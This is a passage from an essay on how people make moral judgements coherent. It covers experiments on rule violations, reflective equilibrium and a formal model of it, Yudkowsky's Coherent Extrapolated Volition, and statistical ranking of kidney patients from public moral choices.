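Someone who hates missing out may choose the second gamble over the first, because the first might pay her €5 when the second would have paid €14. She may choose the third over the second, because the second might pay €3 when the third would have paid €9. But she may choose the first over the third, because her worst regret would be getting €9 from the third when the first would have paid €24. These choices form a circle, and in an earlier experiment with a version of these gambles, 21% of people made exactly these choices. Her regret depends on what the alternative was, as Maurice's feeling of cowardice did when he was planning his holiday.

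But regret did not explain the disagreement. The researchers gave another 112 people the same gambles in the plainer layout that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, which doesn't show what the other gamble would have paid on the same draw. Nobody violated dominance this time, because the better gamble was now obvious. But 83% of the clear violations of transitivity were intentional, an even higher share than before.

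A more important difference was whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked at revisions only by people who had first accepted a rule, so their figures left out anyone who declined the rule, broke it and was happy to have done so. Herweg and colleagues let everyone review every choice and counted everyone. When they excluded people who had declined a rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to a little under half for transitivity.

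That is still weaker than the overwhelming preference Nielsen and Rehbeck found for fixing the choices, so something else must have mattered too. The Ohio study included absurd rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better. The Bonn researchers offered no absurd rules, and on average only 61% of their participants accepted each rule. They called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". They showed people all their choices under a rule at once, so someone who had broken it twice could see a pattern rather than two separate slips. They also avoided telling people that their choices were inconsistent. Any of these changes could have made it easier to reject a rule, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

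Their figure of 70% is probably too high. A participant who declined the assistant, broke the rule and clicked through the review without thinking counts as having broken it on purpose. But people can decline the assistant without rejecting the rule. As Nielsen and Rehbeck note, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway gains little by handing over the choice. The best evidence of intent is that people changed their minds about the rule itself in 29% of the violations classed as intentional and only 3% of those classed as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures understate how often people reject the rules, since they leave out the people most likely to do so.

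Despite their disagreements, the Bonn team, like the Ohio team, found that people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had declined it (41% and 39%). Approving of a rule in the abstract doesn't seem to guide people when they choose.

### When a moral principle meets a counterexample

These percentages can't simply be applied to morality. Transitivity means the same thing whether the options are gambles or rescues, so a person who corrects circular preferences among gambles might well want to correct them among rescues. But a participant who changes a choice between gambles to fit a rule gives up very little and affects nobody else, whereas someone who decides that the bystander may push the man off the footbridge gives up a conviction about killing. Moral principles are also riskier to accept than axioms. Transitivity leaves open what a person should value, but a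 principle such as Numbers, on which only the count of deaths matters, can require an act that the person finds appalling.

One would therefore expect people to protect their verdicts about cases more in morality than in gambling, and to revise the general rule instead. Psychologists found this in two experiments with people who strongly endorsed the utilitarian principle of doing the most good. The participants considered a single dilemma in which the overwhelming majority judged it wrong to do what the principle required. Their confidence in the principle fell, and it remained lower several hours later.

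This is roughly how Thomson argued against Numbers in 1985, and the reverse of what most of the revisers in Ohio did. The participants could have kept their principle and concluded that their reaction to the dilemma was squeamishness, as Tännsjö and Huemer do with the repugnant conclusion. But a dilemma that almost everyone judges the same way is about the hardest case in which to do that. The result doesn't show that people would revise their principles to fit weaker intuitions, such as those about the switch.

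People who spend longer on moral arguments sometimes give up their intuitions instead. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 Princeton students through an introductory course in moral philosophy, along with 62 students who weren't taking it. At the start and end of the semester, both groups gave their views on controversies such as eating meat, abortion and reparations for slavery.

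The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the other students' views, and were more likely to flip from one side to the other. The philosophy students also said they relied more on deliberation and less on intuition than before. Only the decreased reliance on intuition predicted whether their views had moved. Students who came to rely more on deliberation mostly became more confident in their views.

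The students chose their own courses and reported on their own thinking, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The researchers also didn't measure whether the students' new views were more consistent than their old ones. A student who stops trusting her intuitions about eating meat may become more coherent, or may just have swapped one view for another. Still, the results suggest that arguments can change people's verdicts on real moral questions by giving them reasons to doubt an intuition, not only by giving them something new to calculate.

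### Is moral reasoning the repair of inconsistency?

The philosophers Campbell and Kumar think that people change their moral views all the time through what they call consistency reasoning. It starts when a person notices that she has judged two cases differently although she sees no morally relevant difference between them. Since people dislike treating like cases differently, she must either revise the less tenable verdict or live with the inconsistency, and so admit that she has no good reason for either verdict. Rehren and Blunden (2024) set out and criticise this theory in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*.

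Suppose a man thinks it cruel to keep a dog in a cage all its life, but sees nothing wrong with keeping a pig in one. He then learns that pigs suffer just as much. If he can't think of any other difference that matters, he has to change one of his judgements, and the one about the pig is easier to give up. Campbell and Kumar argue that as people learn more about one another, many small revisions like this make societies more equal and inclusive. They apply the theory to changes such as the abolition of slavery and the decline of homophobia.

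Campbell and Kumar draw their experimental evidence from three papers on order effects in trolley cases. They infer that people who judge the footbridge case first see no morally relevant difference between it and the switch case, and so make their verdict on the switch consistent with their verdict on the footbridge.

Rehren and Blunden reply that none of the three papers examined consistency reasoning. Psychologists have other explanations for the effect, such as Wiegmann and Waldmann's, and Campbell and Kumar offer no evidence that theirs is better. The effect is also small. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, reading the footbridge-type case first moved ratings of the switch-type case by half a point on a seven-point scale. People who came to think that slavery was wrong changed their minds much more. Small changes could add up if people reasoned often and the changes lasted. But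 the experiments with the utilitarian principle covered only a few hours, and Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that show how often people reason about morality in everyday life or whether the resulting changes typically last.

The criticism is persuasive. The order effect fits Campbell and Kumar's theory, because people revise the less certain of the two verdicts. But the same effect would appear if the first case swayed people without their considering whether the two cases were alike. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could ask people beforehand which differences between cases matter to them, and later show them pairs of their own verdicts that conflict with their answers. If people then changed a verdict, that would be much stronger evidence that they were repairing an inconsistency.

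The historical evidence is also hard to interpret. Kumar and Campbell show that people gained access to better information about groups they had looked down on, and that moral attitudes towards those groups improved. Rehren and Blunden point out that the people who learned the facts may not have been the people whose attitudes changed. Attitudes might also have changed first and made people more willing to learn, or a third cause, such as growing prosperity, might have produced both. Even if knowledge did change attitudes, it may not have done so through reasoning. When people from different groups meet, prejudice seems to fall mainly because they become less anxious and more sympathetic, with what they learn playing a smaller part.

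Rehren and Blunden conclude only that nobody knows how much moral change consistency reasoning causes, not that such reasoning is rare or useless. People like the man with the pig may be common, but an order effect among people reading about trolleys is not evidence that they exist.

### What people give up

People seem to want some coherence, but less than decision theorists ask for. Most accept a simple rule such as transitivity when they see it stated. Yet in the Ohio experiment, people left more than a third of the conflicts between their choices and the rules they had accepted unresolved, even after someone pointed them out. Tiredness is part of the reason. When people had to pay a dollar to turn down a rule, they accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to review. The share they left alone then rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. But some may have thought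 that a rule was good in general and that their own case was an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite other economists who consider this natural, since a person can side with the rule in one case and with their choice in another without permanently rejecting either.

When people resolve a conflict, they seem to give up whatever they are less sure of. They often give up a choice between two gambles if it was a toss-up, and a principle if it would require something nearly everyone finds wrong. This is sensible, but it means the same person may sometimes change her choices to fit a rule and at other times change a rule to fit her verdict. Resolving one conflict also may not make her views coherent overall. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict separately, and a participant who fixed one could create another with a different rule she had accepted. Some sets of moral principles, such as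 Arrhenius's six, cannot all be true, so no series of these repairs could save all of them.

Weakening a principle also makes it less useful for deciding cases. Someone who decides that Numbers usually, but not always, holds can keep both of her trolley verdicts. But she can no longer use it to settle whether to divert the gas in the chemical plant. She has to decide that case some other way, and if she relies on her immediate reaction, she may well give a different answer next week.

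## Reaching coherence by reflection

Many philosophers think that a person should work back and forth between her principles and her verdicts until they all fit, instead of repairing her views one conflict at a time. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace this method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference in logic. John Rawls later brought it into ethics and called the state it aims at reflective equilibrium.

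### From judgements to principles and back

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgements, which they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose. He also let them discard judgements in which they had little confidence. Joseph Raz objected that doubtful judgements shouldn't be excluded at the start just because people will probably reject them during reflection. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right views who is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but isn't confident about either. Excluding those judgements would remove the ones most likely to change his mind.

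The person next looks for principles that explain her judgements and extend them to new cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she can revise either one. Rawls regarded even firm convictions, such as the belief that racial discrimination is wrong, as only "provisional fixed points". She stops when her principles and judgements agree.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks only for principles that match her initial judgements and makes minor corrections. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred wide reflective equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, so in practice people compare the few rivals they know.

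Suppose a woman starts with four verdicts. She is sure of the first two and only leans towards the others.

- Switch: the bystander may turn the trolley.
- Footbridge: the bystander may not push the man.
- Loop: the bystander may turn the trolley even if the side track loops back, so that only hitting the workman will stop it.
- Fumes (adapted from Foot): a hospital may save five patients by making a drug, although this will release fumes that kill a patient next door who can't be moved.

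In the first round, she tries the principle that one must always bring about the fewest deaths, which requires pushing the man off the footbridge. She is more sure that pushing him is wrong than that the principle is right, so she replaces it with the principle that one may cause a death as a side effect of saving more people, but may not use anyone as a means of saving them.

In the second round, she finds that the new principle matches her verdicts on the switch, the footbridge and the fumes, but forbids turning the trolley in the loop case. She was never confident about that case, so she changes her verdict. The principle now matches all her verdicts, so she stops.

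But suppose she had begun with an idea closer to Thomson's, that one may kill to save more people only by redirecting an existing threat onto fewer people. This principle matches her verdicts on the switch, the footbridge and the loop, but it forbids making the drug, because the fumes are a new threat. She would then give up her verdict on the fumes and settle on this principle instead.

| Case | Initial verdict | After starting from fewest deaths | After starting from redirected threats |
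|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | May | May | May |
| Footbridge | May not | May not | May not |
| Loop | May | May not | May |
| Fumes | May | May | May not |

Wide reflective equilibrium requires her to consider alternatives to the first principle she thought of. But each of the two principles would make her give up one verdict she is unsure of, so she needs a further argument to choose between them. She could keep all four verdicts by saying that a killing is permissible if it is a side effect or results from redirecting a threat. This principle is more complicated, and she may suspect that it only restates her verdicts. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much simplicity matters compared with keeping her initial views.

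All of this assumes that she would give the same four verdicts next week. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, nobody can be coherent while making incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances. Her two doubtful verdicts are probably the most likely to change, and they are the ones that distinguish the two equilibria.

### A formal model of reflection

Critics have long complained that the method is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered by turning it into a computer program. A simulated agent has a set of commitments, which are sentences that it accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The program knows which sentences imply which others. It gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores:

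account = 1 − (a/N)²

simplicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²

faithfulness = 1 − (f/N)²

Here N is the number of yes-or-no questions in the topic. The term a is the number of commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for every implication of the theory that the agent hasn't yet accepted. The theory has p principles and implies c sentences in total, including the principles themselves. The term f is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed. In their main examples, the researchers gave account a weight of 0.35, simplicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.1.

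The agent first picks the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

One of the test cases resembles the trolley example. The agent starts with five commitments, and there are two rival principles. Each principle implies three of the commitments, contradicts a fourth and has no bearing on the fifth. Applying the formulas to three possible positions, in each of which the commitments exactly match the theory, gives these totals:

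| Position | Initial commitments kept | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every initial commitment is its own principle | 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.820 |
| One rival principle, plus the commitment it has no bearing on | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.987 |
| One rival principle alone | 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.992 |

In the simulation, the agent moved from the second position to the third by giving up a commitment that contradicted nothing, because the theory was simpler without it. If faithfulness had been weighted more than a third as heavily as simplicity, the second position would have scored higher than the third. Brandt and other critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that whether the method is too conservative depends on these weights, which its advocates have never specified.

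The researchers proved that the process always settles. No step can lower the total, and there are only finitely many positions, so the agent must eventually run out of improvements. But the final position can depend on chance. In the test case, the two rival principles do equally well, and a random choice at the first step determines which one the agent adopts.

The agent may also settle on a position that isn't the best available, because it changes its theory and its commitments in turn and so can miss an improvement that requires changing both at once. With 500 random sets of initial commitments, it reached a position with the highest possible total 95% of the time. When the researchers varied the weights instead, it did so 88% of the time. Only 75% of these best positions in the first set of runs, and 65% in the second, had a theory that implied every commitment and nothing else. None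 of these percentages measures how often there was only one best position.

The model covers only narrow reflective equilibrium, although Beisbart and colleagues suggest ways to add background theories. A more serious limitation for moral questions is that the agent holds all its commitments equally firmly. The woman in the trolley example gave up her verdict on the loop because she was unsure of it. A simulated agent would give up its verdict on the footbridge just as readily if that improved the total. The researchers say they left out weights for confidence to keep the model simple, and that these would be easy to add.

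### What people would want if they reflected longer

Few people have time for much of this reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI could predict where people's reflection would lead and act on its prediction. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

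Yudkowsky extends this idea from mistakes about facts to conflicts among a person's values. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as what Fred really wants. The AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together.

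Yudkowsky describes three ways the answer could be unreliable, which he calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable, and muddle means that they contradict one another. Distance means that they are so far from the person's present views that the AI could hardly explain them to that person. The AI would act where many people's predicted wishes strongly agreed and few strongly disagreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

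Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure, which could be replaced if people's predicted wishes favored a better one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, warns that this goal is much too difficult for the first advanced AI.

The Arbital page also considers how an AI could help someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could give him the topping he would pick from all three, give him the one he would enjoy most, or let him choose. It could also work out what he would ask for once he understood that his preferences were circular. If his answer depended heavily on how someone explained the problem to him, the AI should use one of the other methods.

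These methods are reasonable for choosing a pizza but less helpful to the charity director choosing among three rescues. How much she would enjoy the result has no bearing on whom she should save, and letting her choose returns her to the original problem. The most promising method for her is to ask what she would want after understanding the circle in her preferences. If her answer depended on the wording of the explanation, she would learn only that her concerns don't settle whom to save.

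### Different routes, different endings

Rawls accepted that the path a person's reflection takes might affect where she ends up. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013), a blog post about Yudkowsky's proposal, explains why having an AI predict her reflection doesn't remove this difficulty. Nobody can take in all the knowledge in the world, so the AI must decide what to tell its model of her, and in what order. She might care more about others after a hundred heartwarming stories than after a hundred stories of cruelty.

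Advocates of wide reflective equilibrium reply that a person can learn about order effects from psychology and correct for them. But extra reflection didn't protect philosophers from these effects, which weakens the reply. Yudkowsky has a better answer, which is to work out the results of several routes of reflection and leave open any question on which the results differ. The woman with the four verdicts would then keep her views on the switch and the footbridge, which she holds whichever principle she starts from, and suspend judgement on the loop and the fumes.

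Someone must still decide which routes of reflection count, since a year of reading only propaganda shouldn't count. Yudkowsky hoped that the procedure could improve its own rules, but conceded that different starting rules might lead to different final rules, each best by its own standard. He was content with this as long as the result was a good place to live. But he would then need a standard independent of those rules to tell which results are good.

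Agreement between routes isn't always reassuring either. In a comment on his own post, Armstrong imagines ten trillion moral starting points that lead to only a thousand end points. He thinks this would mean that the process had determined the outcome more than people's initial values had. Another commenter replied that there may be far fewer satisfactory moral views than starting points. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting the end points, but it would help to know why the views changed along the way.

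### A chain of small steps

Armstrong's post describes a different danger. He imagines wanting to be more altruistic and becoming so in stages. He comes to care equally about all sentient creatures, then about all living things, and finally about objects, whose destruction he can't bear. Each version of him approves of the next change, but the first would have been appalled by the last.

In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested showing this chain to the AI as an example of what not to do. He imagined the AI asking which step was the first forbidden, and what general rule forbade it. Some readers blamed the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague to be a definite improvement. Another blamed the last step, because the earlier ones at least had reasons. Their disagreement suggests that people can recognise a bad ending more easily than find the mistake that led to it.

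One possible safeguard is to let the original person reject the outcome. A reader objected that an eighteenth-century man might have refused to give rights to black people on the grounds that women would be next. He would have been wrong to refuse, even though he was right about where the argument led. Yudkowsky had raised the same worry in 2004, when he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He wrote that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

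Another reader proposed simulating an argument between the first and last versions of the person, and accepting the change only if the last version could convince the first. This is a better test than the first version's immediate reaction, because it lets the eighteenth-century man hear the reasons. But the test requires a way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and the readers couldn't agree on one. The last version might also have different standards for persuasion and consider hypnosis acceptable.

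Yudkowsky suggested a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted result before the AI acted on it and could only approve or reject it. This might prevent a catastrophe, but a judge shocked by the result would still have to decide whether it was a mistake or moral progress.

### When people don't converge

Different people start with different judgements, so even careful reflection may leave them disagreeing. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community in which every agent was certain to reach its own equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how the agents deliberated.

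The philosopher T. M. Scanlon advises someone who disagrees with another careful thinker to look for where their reasoning diverged. Perhaps one of them started from a judgement the other finds doubtful, or never considered an important principle. If she can find no mistake on either side, she may conclude that both views are equally justified. Scanlon calls this pluralism and denies that it amounts to relativism, since calling the views "equally justified" is itself a judgement about them.

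That may satisfy two philosophers, but it doesn't tell a government or an AI which view to act on. The Arbital page recommends acting where people agree and leaving the rest alone. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by a machine, for example, and nobody needs to agree on pizza toppings. Moral disagreements are often harder to leave alone. If some people think farming animals is a terrible wrong and others see nothing the matter with it, leaving the practice alone favours the second group. The page answers that strength of feeling should count, so a minority who cared deeply about animals could outweigh a majority who hardly cared.

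This doesn't help if the majority cares deeply about something terrible. Yudkowsky considered it "a real possibility" that 80% of people, after full reflection, would allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to rule this out in advance, because whoever wrote the exception would be imposing their own morality on everybody else. The Arbital page adds a check that could reject the result based on the predicted wishes of the people who contributed to building the AI. It would be hard to object to stopping torture, but the check gives more power to the contributors' reflection than to other people's.

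### Coherent and wrong

The oldest objection to the method is that a moral outlook may be coherent without being true. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so making such beliefs consistent may produce only a coherent fiction. This objection would apply even if everyone converged on the same outlook.

Counting only considered judgements removes some errors, such as those due to fear, ignorance or self-interest, but not wicked beliefs that people hold calmly. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that on the usual account, even the judgement that one is morally required to kill at random could count as considered. Most defenders of the method still refuse to exclude judgements because of their content, since deciding what to exclude is part of what reflection is for.

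Catherine Elgin gives initial judgements a different role. She thinks that giving them some weight protects against views that fit together merely because someone has ignored whatever didn't fit. Baumberger and Brun similarly argue, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. The formal model's score for faithfulness has the same purpose. It penalises reaching coherence by discarding initial judgements, but doesn't protect someone whose initial judgements were badly wrong.

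Wide reflective equilibrium also tests moral principles against beliefs the person holds for other reasons. For example, a theory of punishment that assumes prison deters crime has to fit the evidence on whether it does. Daniels adds that this outside support must be independent. Suppose someone defends her belief that nobody should be very badly off with the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she accepts the theory only because she already holds that belief, the theory adds no support to it.

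These tests would expose many, but not all, outlooks that are coherent but mistaken. Someone with an unshakeable commitment to random killing could accept all of modern science and keep his principle. Defenders of the method say the fault is his, and compare him to a scientist who follows proper procedures but refuses to give up creationism. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the creationist has to explain away fossils, whereas the killer has to explain away only other people's moral judgements, which he doesn't share. Scanlon's more modest and safer reply is that even if someone has searched conscientiously for reflective equilibrium, we need not conclude that his principles are justified, or that he is justified in accepting them.

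### What would count as success

If one person can reach several equilibria, reflection can't be expected to lead to a unique answer. A more reasonable standard is that her final position is coherent, that she endorses it after seeing what she gave up, and that she has not discarded what she was surest of. She may still abandon a firm conviction, but only because of something she is even surer of.

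Both endings of the trolley example meet this standard, because the woman kept her verdicts on the switch and the footbridge and gave up only a verdict she had doubted. Armstrong's imaginary self probably fails it, since he was presumably very sure at first that people matter more than rocks. Meeting the standard does not make anyone's values right, since a slave owner in 1800 might have met it while still believing in slavery.

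Someone might be equally certain of Arrhenius's six principles about populations and of the claim that worlds have a complete and transitive ranking. These beliefs can't all be true, so she can become coherent only by giving up something she was as sure of as anything else. More reflection will help only if it makes her less sure of one of them.

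## Fitting one consistent rule to inconsistent judgements

Reflection makes people's views coherent by changing their minds, but a statistician can produce a coherent ranking from the inconsistent judgements people already make. She collects many verdicts, assumes that each reflects a fixed score plus random noise, estimates the scores, and uses the resulting formula to decide new cases. Psychologists first tried this on judgements about matters of fact, where they could check the answers.

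### Formulas that outperform the people they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. They had seen only the results of a personality test, which gave 11 scores for each of 861 patients, and had rated how psychotic each patient seemed. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings, meaning a formula that multiplies every test score by a weight and adds up the results:

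predicted rating = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁.

Goldberg chose the weights that best reproduced each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. When he built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

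His explanation is that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they don't apply their own weights reliably. A formula applies them reliably, but it loses any insight that weights can't express. In Goldberg's data, departing from the weights lowered the typical psychologist's correlation by about 0.07, and such insights made up for about 0.04 of that loss.

Averaging also removes noise. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and replacing that average with a formula lowered the correlation slightly. But a formula is much cheaper than 29 psychologists. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and found that formulas fitted to people's judgements were generally more accurate than those people. The advantage was larger when the outcome was an objective fact than when it was a test score or somebody's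 opinion.

The sizes of the weights may hardly matter, as Dawes explained in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), so the psychologists did not necessarily know the right weights and apply them carelessly. He and a colleague decided only whether each piece of information should count for or against, put all the information on a common scale, and drew the sizes of the weights at random. They did this ten thousand times for each of five studies, and also tried equal weights. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

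| What people were judging | The judges | Formulas copied from them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

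Random weights roughly matched or beat the judges' own in every study except the last. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found that random weights, applied consistently, outperformed experts in three sets of hiring decisions. So the formulas' success shows that people are unreliable, but is only weak evidence that their underlying weights are wise.

When the judgements are moral, no later diagnosis will reveal whether Ann should have received the liver ahead of Ben. A formula could reproduce a doctor's usual verdicts more reliably than she does, but this is an improvement only if those verdicts are right. Goldberg quotes a warning that if all the judges share a misconception, the formula will reproduce it. Nor could anyone defend random weights in ethics by pointing out that they predict well, because people disagree about what the weights should be,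 such as how much age should count against need.

Dawes did describe one dispute about values that equal weights helped to settle. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would better stop people from firing back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the existing one and less risk of injury, and everyone accepted it. The choice was easy because the new bullet was better than the old one in every respect, whereas no option is best for both patients when two need the same kidney.

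Dawes also had an ethical argument for applying a rule consistently. Suppose an admissions committee makes an exception for an applicant with a low score and a special talent. It then has to reject someone with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

### A ranking that has to be transitive

When the data are choices between pairs, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option i a positive score pᵢ and assumes that

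P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

An option with three times the score of another should therefore be chosen over it 75% of the time.

Suppose 100 people compare three patients, A, B and C, two at a time. They choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. The usual estimate is the set of scores that makes these choices most probable. In this model, those scores are the ones that correctly predict how many times each patient is chosen in total. People chose A 110 times (70 against B and 40 against C), B 100 times and C 90 times. If we set B's score at 1, A's is about 1.14 and C's is about 0.87.

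| Choice | What people did | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% |

The model ranks the patients A, B, C. A hospital that always followed the ranking would give A the kidney ahead of C, although most people chose C.

This ranking is transitive because it is based on numerical scores. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. The model would have produced a transitive ranking whatever people had chosen, so its coherence is no evidence that they are coherent. The scores don't show the circle in people's choices, but the prediction errors do. Each prediction is wrong by about 17 percentage points, far more than chance would explain with 100 people.

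The circle isn't evidence that any one person is incoherent, either. Suppose 40 of the 100 people rank the patients A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 30 rank them C, A, B. Together they would produce exactly the percentages above, even though each person's preferences are transitive and nobody made a mistake. The model would treat their disagreement as noise around a shared set of scores that none of them holds.

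### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A kidney exchange is for patients whose willing donor has an incompatible kidney. If each of two donors is compatible with the other's patient, they can swap. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney, but several sets may do equally well. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used the public's moral judgements to break these ties.

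They first asked 100 people which facts about patients ought to count. The most popular answers were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. This gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and everyone judged every pair. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 choices. The last column below is calculated from the scores using the model's formula.

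| Patient | Score | Predicted share choosing this patient over the next one down |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 1.000 | 81% |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 70% |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 60% |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 66% |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 60% |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 68% |
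| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 80% |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 0.003 | |

The researchers simulated five years of a kidney exchange, with and without these scores. About 62% of patients found a match either way. But with the scores, the patients at the top of the table were matched nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of the difference was among patients and donors whose blood types made them hard to match.

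Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, and the results barely changed. The algorithm was using almost nothing except the patients' order. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up paper, makes the same point about individual choices, noting that such an algorithm always saves the patient at the top of the table over the healthy young heavy drinker.

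The healthy 70-year-old who drinks little would lose every tie to that heavy drinker, even though the model predicts that two choices in five would favour the older patient.

Following the majority every time is defensible because it treats identical patients identically, whereas a lottery that gave the older patient a two-in-five chance would not. But a patient who loses every tie may wrongly conclude that the public was nearly unanimous.

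The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's because people rarely chose against her, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving her four times as important. Nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients, so the researchers never let the scores reduce the number of transplants. They presented the system as a proof of concept and did not recommend these scores for real patients. They also acknowledged that a system trained on people's moral judgements can match only some of them, because the judgements are inconsistent.

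### A change of mind or a slip

If a person chooses differently on Monday and Thursday, the model treats the difference as noise. But she may have thought of something new by Thursday, in which case the later answer should count for more. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for ways to tell such changes of mind from noise.

The researchers asked people to choose between kidney patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

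On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less steady when the features were evenly divided. People who seemed to weigh more features were also less steady.

To find out whether people's weights had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often each person's models chose the same patient in 10,000 random pairs. If a person's answers vary but her models agree, her weights are probably stable and her answers noisy, whereas disagreement between her models suggests that her weights may have changed.

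The researchers divided the 404 people at the midpoint of each measure. Of these, 147 had relatively steady answers and models, and 153 had neither. Another 55 had steady models but wavering answers, and they kept weighing many features. The other 49 had steady answers but changing models. People with steady answers tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them.

That last pattern could mean that they had worked out what they cared about, or that they were tired and had stopped reading the rest. Someone whose weights keep changing may not have formed a view yet, or may prefer to consider each case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't include people's reasons.

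Even the evidence that weights changed is weaker than it looks, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will come out somewhat differently each time, even if the person's values never change. The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures may have given noisier answers. The effect of time is better evidence, since noise alone should make sessions a week apart differ no more than sessions two days apart. Models agreed less as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. So some people's weights probably drifted a little, though growing boredom could produce the same result.

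### Why behaviour can't reveal mistakes

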